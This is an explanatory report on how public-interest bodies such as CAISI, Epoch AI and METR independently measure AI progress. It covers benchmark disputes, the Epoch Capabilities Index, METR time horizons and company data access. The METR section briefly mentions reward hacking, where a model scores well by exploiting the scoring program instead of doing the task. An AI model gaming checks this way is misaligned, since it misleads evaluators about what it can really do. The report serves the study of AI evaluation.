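# Independent measurement of AI progress: public-interest bodies and their access to data

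## What independent measurement of AI progress means

Independent measurement of AI progress means tracking the development of artificial intelligence without having to trust the claims of the companies that build it. This work is done by public-interest bodies, which are nonprofits, university groups, government institutes and statistics offices that measure AI for the public and that no AI company owns. They produce indicators, which are quantities measured repeatedly in the same way to show change over time. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models of their time, publish many figures about themselves and also hold most of the data needed to check those figures.

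Companies and outside evaluators can reach different conclusions about how far a model is behind its competitors. In the spring of 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published test scores for its model V4 Pro that put it about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both roughly two months old at the time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office, ran its own tests and found in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

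The disagreement came from the choice of tests, and there is no sign that DeepSeek made up its scores. CAISI reran one of the company's benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), the science test GPQA-Diamond, and got the same result. V4 Pro scored 90% on it and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. V4 Pro trailed by more on two tests that DeepSeek's report did not include. It scored 44% against 60% for Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a set of programming tasks that CAISI wrote and has not published, and 46% against 63% on a non-public part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

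A reader has some reason to prefer CAISI's estimate. CAISI committed itself to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, whereas a company can choose to publish only the scores that make it look good. A model is also unlikely to have seen unpublished questions during training, while the answers to a public benchmark may be in its training data. But because the questions are secret, nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench. CAISI is also part of a government that sees China as a rival in AI, so a reader who doubts its motives has to take the PortBench result on trust.

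Something similar happened in July 2026 with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The company placed its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

Still, self-reported scores are often accurate. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, compared the GPQA scores that developers reported for leading models of 2023 to 2025 with its own runs, and found close agreement for most developers. But a company chooses which results to report and which settings to use, including the settings for its rivals' models. When OpenAI launched its model Astra in September 2026, Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of the announcement and found that a score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had fallen from 87.8% to 78% within three hours, then risen to 83% by the next day. Astra's score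 on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 changed much less, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created that test, independently measured 99.9%. OpenAI described adjustments between draft and final version as normal.

### Four kinds of indicator

Test scores are only one way to follow AI development. Some indicators measure inputs, meaning the chips, computation, money and staff that go into making AI. One example is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Other indicators measure capabilities, or what the finished models can do. These include CAISI's tests and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

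Indicators of economic use track who adopts AI and what they pay for it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd charted the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini. Revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold when Todd wrote in 2026. Revenue is a rough guide to how much buyers benefit from AI because, as Todd notes, prices can diverge from value, and competition from free models probably pushes prices below it.

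The remaining kind concerns the companies' own research, especially how much of it AI now does. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. From this figure, Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, calculated that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output if each line of code is as good as it was before 2025 (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Anyone can redo the calculation, but only Anthropic can count the code or check whether its quality has held up.

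### Levels of access

How much an outside body can measure depends on how much the company lets it see.

| Level of access | What the outsider gets | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Public records | Research papers, company filings, press reports, trade data | Estimates of inputs and of use in the economy |
| Product access | What any customer can use | Capabilities of released models |
| Pre-release access | A model before its launch | Capabilities before the public meets them |
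| Inside access | Internal records, staff and sometimes internal models, which the company uses but has not released | Indicators of the company's own research, and exact figures for inputs |

Evaluators sometimes need more access to a model than customers get. In June 2026 several independent organisations tried to evaluate Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released with safeguards against misuse. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, the model refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. On a benchmark called ProgramBench, the rate of such fallbacks was 100%. When CAISI needed American models to compare with GLM-5.2, it avoided this problem by testing versions of Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that had system-level safeguards switched off and are not available to ordinary customers.

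Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, are easier to evaluate independently. CAISI ran the DeepSeek and Z.ai models on its own cloud servers, where neither company could alter or withdraw them during testing. Similarly, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 "Partnership" and its evaluations of the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement".

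Neither route gives outsiders access to a company's internal research. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun to admit embedded evaluators from METR, who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. In the announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic also explains why it does not publish the information instead: some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". People without inside access therefore have to estimate even the size of a training run.

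### The parts of independence

A measurement can be independent in some respects and not others, depending on who pays for it, who chooses the method, who holds the data, and who, if anyone, can veto publication. In the DeepSeek evaluation, the company had none of these roles. The US government paid, CAISI chose the tests and produced the scores itself, and DeepSeek had no say over the text.

METR's position at Anthropic was more mixed. Its staff spent eleven weeks there in the autumn of 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which companies measure the use of their models. Anthropic owned the data and had the right to remove non-public information from the published text. METR's *Independent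 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, and it had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Readers can learn what METR concluded and roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR that the evidence supports its conclusions.

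Control over the method matters even when the evaluator may criticise freely. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic based part of a risk report on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report and judged that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. This finding was useful, but it could not make up for the lack of a better survey.

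Some critics think these formal arrangements miss the larger problem. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Social ties are more worrying when a body publishes a judgement based on private evidence than when it publishes a benchmark score that others can reproduce. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that because there are no settled methods yet for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, talk of "auditing" is premature and the evidence should be open for others to debate.

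### Proposals for government monitoring in 2021 and 2023

People were asking several of these questions before today's evaluators worked much with frontier companies. In 2021, Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments measure AI systematically, much as they measure inflation or road traffic.

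Whittlestone and Clark argued that companies were deploying facial recognition, tools for faking video and recommendation systems faster than governments could understand them. Governments mostly responded by calling in experts, which was slow and haphazard, even though the field was constantly producing usable data. Whittlestone and Clark distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to show a trend. Their main example was bias in facial recognition. In 2018 an academic project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred systems and found significant disparities. Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of such results instead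 of periodic audits like these two.

They also wanted governments to track which research topics attracted papers, how scores on standard benchmarks changed, and how much computation and money the leading results required. They suggested tracking AI adoption by sector, cases of harm, and the share of talent, data and computing power that different actors controlled. They paid particular attention to inputs, because a rise in computation might give earlier warning than a test score. Where no good measure existed, as in robotics, a government could create one by holding competitions.

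Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments set the objectives and keep control of the core datasets and search tools, while universities and companies could do some of the work under contract. They expected this to produce results that fitted the needs of policy and to train officials who understood the technology. The plan could fail, they warned, because a government might set up a measurement body that was poorly connected to the people making decisions. They therefore recommended small pilot projects, each with a clear customer inside government.

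In a footnote to their proposal, Whittlestone and Clark asked only for what "a standard customer could expect to get" and ruled out privileged access to corporate information, though they allowed that security work might involve companies sharing confidential information with the state. Customer access suited the questions of 2021, when outsiders could often work out a model's training compute from the paper describing it. It would not cover a company's internal research, and none of the measures they listed concerned AI systems that do AI research. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did nothing, the gap in knowledge between states and companies would widen, and the private sector would end up funding measurement that served its own commercial interests.

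By 2023 companies had become less open. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training compute and dataset construction out of its technical report on the model, citing competition and safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, included this among its examples in *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a study of how the UK government could monitor AI. The Institute used Whittlestone and Clark's definitions but went further than they had on access.

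Its authors looked at who was already keeping track and found the coverage thin:

- Developers did not systematically report the computation they used for training and deployment, or the size and provenance of their training data. Epoch's database covered more than 500 models, but where a developer stayed silent Epoch had to estimate, and it missed unreleased models altogether.
- The main overviews of the field appeared once a year and aged quickly. Venture capitalists wrote one of them, the State of AI Report.
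- The AI Incident Database depended on news stories and user reports, so it probably favoured spectacular failures over common minor ones.
- Benchmarks measured accuracy far better than bias or social effects, and published scores often came without the means to reproduce them.
- Several trackers depended on volunteers or on small organisations that might not last.

The institute argued that a government could fill gaps that no private tracker could. It could require developers to report in a standard format, and require cloud providers to ask for documentation before renting out computing power for training. Companies might share commercially sensitive information with the government in confidence, and a statute could compel those that refused, which would give it far more access than a standard customer had in 2021. The institute did not want central government to collect everything, because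 other public bodies already have some of the knowledge needed. A medicines regulator, for example, already knows the makers of diagnostic devices and how hospitals use them.

It proposed three pilots: a national register of harms and failures, regular statistics on the use of computation, and a request that companies tell the government before they begin large training runs. Computation seemed the most practical thing to count because it was easier to observe than talent or data, although the paper warned that more efficient training could make it a poorer guide to capability. The paper called for the pilots to start immediately. The government had announced central functions for monitoring AI risks in March 2023, but expected to need more than a year to get the first versions running.

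## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one scale from many public tests

A benchmark can track progress only while models get some of it right and some of it wrong. Very weak models all score near zero and very strong ones all score near 100%, so the scores no longer separate better models from worse ones. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading models have reached the top, which now happens quickly. FrontierMath is a set of research-level mathematics problems that can take experts hours or days. At the beginning of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on its hardest tier. By the summer, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the current version of that tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

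Measuring a trend over several years requires connecting old benchmarks to new ones. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which used only existing scores, covering about 200 models. It applied item response theory, a technique from education research for comparing students who sat different exams.

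### How a score becomes a place on the scale

The method gives each model a single number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, on the same scale, and a slope, a, which sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. The formula is

expected score = S(a × (C − D)), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

S is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when x is 0. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50% on it.

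Suppose two benchmarks have a slope of 0.1 and difficulties of 140 and 160. A model with a capability of 150 should score S(1), or about 73%, on the easier one and S(−1), or about 27%, on the harder one. If a second model has taken only the harder benchmark, a third has taken only the easier one, and both scored 50%, their capabilities are 160 and 140. They are 20 points apart on the same scale, even though they have no test in common.

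Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so Epoch estimates them together with the capabilities, using models that have taken several of the same tests. In Epoch's data, for example, Grok-3 mini scored 78% on a mock version of an American mathematics competition and 6% on FrontierMath, while the larger Grok 3 scored 56% and 4%. Many pairs of scores like these establish how much harder FrontierMath is.

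Slopes vary considerably between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a programming test, with the reasoning test ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark is better at separating models of similar ability, but it saturates sooner. Going from 20% to 80% takes a capability gain of only about 13 points on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML.

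Saturated benchmarks are uninformative because a small change in a score near 100% implies a large change in capability. Solving the formula for capability gives D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / a for a model that scores p. With a slope of 0.1, a rise from 50% to 54% corresponds to 1.6 points of capability, and a rise from 95% to 99% to more than 16. Near the top, a few questions with wrong answer keys could shift the estimate by a year's worth of progress. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

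### Anchors and error bars

The formula uses only the difference between C and D, multiplied by the slope. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore has to fix the scale by convention, and it sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

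According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, only the differences between scores are meaningful, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though its practical consequences may differ. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could finish on METR's tests.

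The error bars come from the scatter of actual scores around the curve. A model may do better than its capability predicts on one benchmark and worse on another. Some benchmarks are noisier than others, so Epoch estimates the noise of each one separately, then works out which capabilities are plausible given all of a model's scores. It publishes the average of these plausible values, with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true capability if the statistical model is right. The two anchor models have no error bars because every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

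Epoch adopted this Bayesian approach in November 2026. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) gives two reasons, better-justified error bars and direct comparisons between models. For example, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Switching to the Bayesian approach moved scores for models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

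The new approach's noise model cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. This may be because, under the formula, a score of 99.9% implies a capability 23 points higher than a score of 99% when the slope is 0.1. The treatment of perfect scores will probably matter more as benchmarks saturate and more models reach 100%.

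The intervals also rest on the assumption that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues call an over-simplification. Epoch publishes separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, and the top model can differ between them. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a record 170 for Astra in mathematics. In software engineering, Astra scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

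### Has progress sped up?

The table lists some of the models that held the record when they came out. The scores up to April 2026 come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, and the last two from Bogaart and colleagues.

| Release | Model | Company | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130 (anchor) |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 143 |
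| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150 (anchor) |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 162 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 174 |

Epoch AI first looked for a change of pace in models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the record scores and estimated from the data when the slope changed. The best fit put the change in April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 points a year afterwards, so the pace nearly doubled. The uncertainty is large because only 17 models set records over the whole period. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

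Because the two lines had to meet, this analysis could not distinguish a lasting acceleration from a sudden jump. A jump was plausible because in September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. If that technique had given models a single large boost and progress had then continued at its earlier rate, the joined lines would still have shown a steeper slope for a while.

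Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this in April with eight kinds of curve, including a single straight line, an exponential, and two separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Epoch fitted each curve to the early part of the data and checked how well it predicted later models. The separate lines did best overall, and showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the exact rate of growth.

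By September 2026, with more data, Epoch AI estimated the pace at 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for earlier models. When the first reasoning models appeared, their trend line was already almost five points above the older one. That jump equaled about nine months of progress at the old rate, so most of the rise since then has come from the faster trend.

It is uncertain how general the acceleration is. The April report found it in the ECI, in METR's measure of task length and in an index of mathematics tests, but not in an index built from WeirdML. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, conditions that companies have not concentrated on in recent training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated rely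 heavily on programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in both fields, so companies can train models on huge numbers of problems by rewarding correct answers. Progress may have been slower in work that is harder to check.

Fable 5.2's score of 174 is about six points, or five months of progress, above the trend that Epoch fitted in September, and right at the upper edge of the range Epoch expected for the next record. Bogaart and colleagues mention the possibility that AI is speeding up AI research, but they caution that the score is one data point. A few more releases might settle the matter. When Ho and colleagues simulated an abrupt doubling in the pace of progress, their method reliably detected it within two to three months. A gradual change would probably take longer to detect.

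A model's score can also change without the model being retested, because Epoch refits all the scores together whenever it adds results. Lee reported a score of 166 for Astra, and by November it was 169. Three points is more than two months of progress at the recent rate, so small differences between new models deserve little weight.

### Company scores and independent scores

The ECI combines scores from benchmarks Epoch AI runs itself, including FrontierMath and GPQA-Diamond, with scores from independent leaderboards. It also uses scores from developers' own reports, especially for older benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only their best results, but says that its own runs and the leaderboards include results however they turn out, which reduces the bias without removing it.

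Honest evaluators can get different scores from the same test. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%. It attributed the gap to differences in settings, but could not identify them because evaluators often do not publish their prompts. Formatting alone can change scores substantially. Some older models scored about 15% on this multiple-choice test, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because they did not give their answers in the required format.

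The gap was larger for OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 with a reported score of about 25% on FrontierMath. When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch measured about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*). In *OpenAI’s o3*, Crouse (2025) took the discrepancy as a reason to examine benchmark claims closely.

The two figures came from different models and possibly from different sets of problems. According to BusinessGhana, Epoch said that OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas its own run used 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that all released versions were smaller than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, confirmed that the company had optimised the public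 version for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's 25% may well have been accurate, but it applied to a model that customers could not use.

Companies can also gain an advantage by testing many versions of a model and publishing one. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks models publicly by these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies could test variants there privately and choose which to make public. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators replied that any developer could submit models for testing, and that a company that submitted more was not treating the others unfairly.

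Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even if nobody cheats. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and chance moves each one's rating up or down, with a standard deviation of ten points. On average, the highest-rated variant will be rated about 20 points too high. The ECI avoids this problem in vote-based rankings because it requires scores between 0 and 1 and so excludes those rankings. But a developer can select among private variants on any benchmark before it writes its report, and nobody outside would know how many it tried.

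### Money from the companies under test

Two of the companies Epoch ranks have paid for parts of its work. Google DeepMind funded the Rosetta Stone paper, and two of the paper's five authors, Samuel Albanie and Rohin Shah, came from DeepMind's safety team. Epoch AI says the index itself is an independent product to which it holds full rights.

Epoch publishes the code and the scores, so anyone can recalculate the index or try another formula. The results also don't appear to favour Google, since every model that set a new record between December 2025 and the end of August 2026 came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Choosing the benchmarks involves more judgement. Epoch looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, but another body could apply the same criteria and choose different ones.

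OpenAI's role in FrontierMath is harder to dismiss. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems. OpenAI owns them and had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3 on 20 December 2024. The public learned of OpenAI's funding only that day, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about it.

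Epoch admitted that it had communicated badly and promised that in future it would tell contributors about funding and data access from the start. It said that high-quality tests are expensive and that it had approached several funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. It also described two safeguards: OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch was preparing 50 more problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. The Decoder reported, however, that the agreement not to train on the problems was only verbal.

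The second safeguard is stronger because outsiders cannot verify a promise about training. A model that had memorised the other solutions would do noticeably worse on the 50 that Epoch held back. It also counts in Epoch's favour that, three months after the controversy, it published the 10% result for o3, which embarrassed OpenAI, the company that had paid for the test. OpenAI's access has not guaranteed it the lead either. On the hardest tier, its GPT-5.5 scored about 75% when Fable 5 scored 88%.

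OpenAI still has some unfair advantage because it can study problems that its competitors have never seen. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) still carries a notice of OpenAI's exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Epoch AI shows models' full answers on GPQA-Diamond, but for FrontierMath it shows only their answers to ten public questions. Readers therefore have to trust most of the marking, as they do with CAISI's PortBench. The damage to the ECI is limited because FrontierMath is a small part of its large collection of tests.

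### Real work and unreleased models

Companies can train models to do well on benchmarks without making them better at much else, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the ECI overestimates such models. To test something closer to real work, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. Fable 5.1 and Astra did best, averaging 65%, when both were near the top of many conventional benchmarks.

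The index also covers only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 to the public in June 2026, so independent evaluators could not score it. Fable 5 was publicly available, but its safeguards passed some tasks to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and evaluators had to decide how to count those tasks. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, recorded such fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the company counted Opus 4.8's answers towards Fable 5's score, while another evaluator, Vals AI, published scores both with and without them.

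The ECI dates each model by its release, although the company may have finished it and started using it internally months before. A constant delay would only make the trend run late, but a changing delay also alters its slope. Suppose that capability grows by 14 points a year and that over one year companies cut the delay from six months to three. The models released in that year would reflect fifteen months of development, so the index would rise by 17.5 points, and progress would appear to have sped up by a quarter even though research had gone no faster. Lengthening delays could also hide a real acceleration. Outsiders would need completion dates to correct for this, and companies do not routinely publish them.

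Anthropic can avoid some of these problems with its own version of the index, AECI. A page of notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* traces it to the company's safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026. AECI uses the same statistical approach but combines public benchmarks with unpublished internal ones. The company can score a model as soon as it is ready, whether or not it plans to release it. Outsiders cannot recalculate the result because they have neither the models nor the internal tests. METR could examine AECI only from inside the company, which it did in the autumn of 2026, finding an acceleration in the index.

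## METR's time horizon: how long a task an AI can finish

METR measures AI capability in a more familiar unit than ECI points, the time a skilled person needs to do a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's graph of these horizons is one of the best-known charts of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who thought the graph was where many people first came across the idea that AI would be important.

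A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though readers often mistake it for the time the AI spends working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From tasks to hours

METR first collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that software can score. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest more than a day. A long task has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

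METR then pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, METR records four hours. The professionals have never seen the project before, and someone who knew the code well would probably be faster. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours.

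To test a model, METR connects it to software that lets it run commands, and adjusts this set-up on a small, separate group of tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Staff check for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct any affected scores.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. It uses the same logistic function S as the ECI, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty:

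chance of success = S(b × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs to finish the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, that chance is 50%.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.7. Its chance of success is 80% when the expression inside S equals ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.7 gives about two halvings of the task's length, so the 80% horizon is about one hour. Two doublings give 16 hours, and the model should succeed on about 20% of tasks that long.

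Real models show similar gaps. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

The 50% figure is better for following a trend, because it depends less on the exact shape of the curve. The 80% figure is more useful for deciding what to hand over to an AI. Someone who can check the result quickly and try again may be happy with a model that fails half the time, but tasks where failure is expensive or hard to notice need more reliability. Even at the 80% horizon, the model fails one time in five. With the slope in the example, the 99% horizon would be only two and a half minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could badly distort the result.

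A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks that are all about as long as its 50% horizon. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The record up to spring 2026

METR introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. An earlier version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found a similar trend for 80% horizons, which were about a fifth as long.

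METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15. The removed tasks generally had confusing instructions, had scoring errors or were easy for models to cheat on. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

The new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about seven months, although METR had not retested the oldest models.

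The table shows 50% horizons on the enlarged set. The first five rows are METR's January figures, and the sixth is from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Release | Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| April 2025 | o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
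| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The last two intervals are very wide because METR had few tasks left that the models could not do. The interval for Mythos Preview lies inside the one for Opus 4.6, so the horizons alone are weak evidence that the newer model was better. Mythos Preview's interval, from 8.5 to 55 hours, spans 2.7 doublings, or almost a year of progress at the pace since 2023. When METR added the model to its graph in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

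Estimates of the longest time horizons are sensitive to small changes in the tasks or the analysis. Joel Becker of METR told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 (*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that correcting an error in METR's curve fitting lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

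### The cost of timing people

METR could fix this with harder tasks, but it would need to know how long they take people. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Fifty such tasks with two attempts each would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work, and cost at least $800,000. The actual cost would be higher because some people would fail, and METR averages only the successful times.

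METR can probably afford this. METR's *Updates* reports that the organization raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Finding the people may be harder, since many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to spend a month on a test. The models also improve while the work is being done. For these reasons, METR already relies heavily on estimates. In the January set, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

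Researchers could also infer human times from AI models' results. *BRIDGE* (2026) investigates this approach, arguing that timing people directly requires a separate human study for every benchmark. Inferred times would be much cheaper, but they would make the time horizon less informative. If a task counts as long because it is difficult for models, human time is no longer an independent standard for judging them. Someone would still have to time people on a sample of long tasks to check that difficulty for models matches human time on those tasks.

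The measure may not suit very long tasks. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, expected the leading model's time horizon to be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March Cotra expected more than 100 hours and wondered whether the concept would start to break down for tasks worth several weeks of work (quoted in Import AI, 2026). People who work on something for weeks usually consult colleagues, get feedback and change their plans. Self-contained tasks leave out most of this. If METR included it, two people might take very different amounts of time and produce results that are hard to compare.

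### The November 2026 update

METR published a larger revision on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated publicly available models on skills that matter for AI research and development. METR kept the time horizon but added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. It also added more open-ended tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

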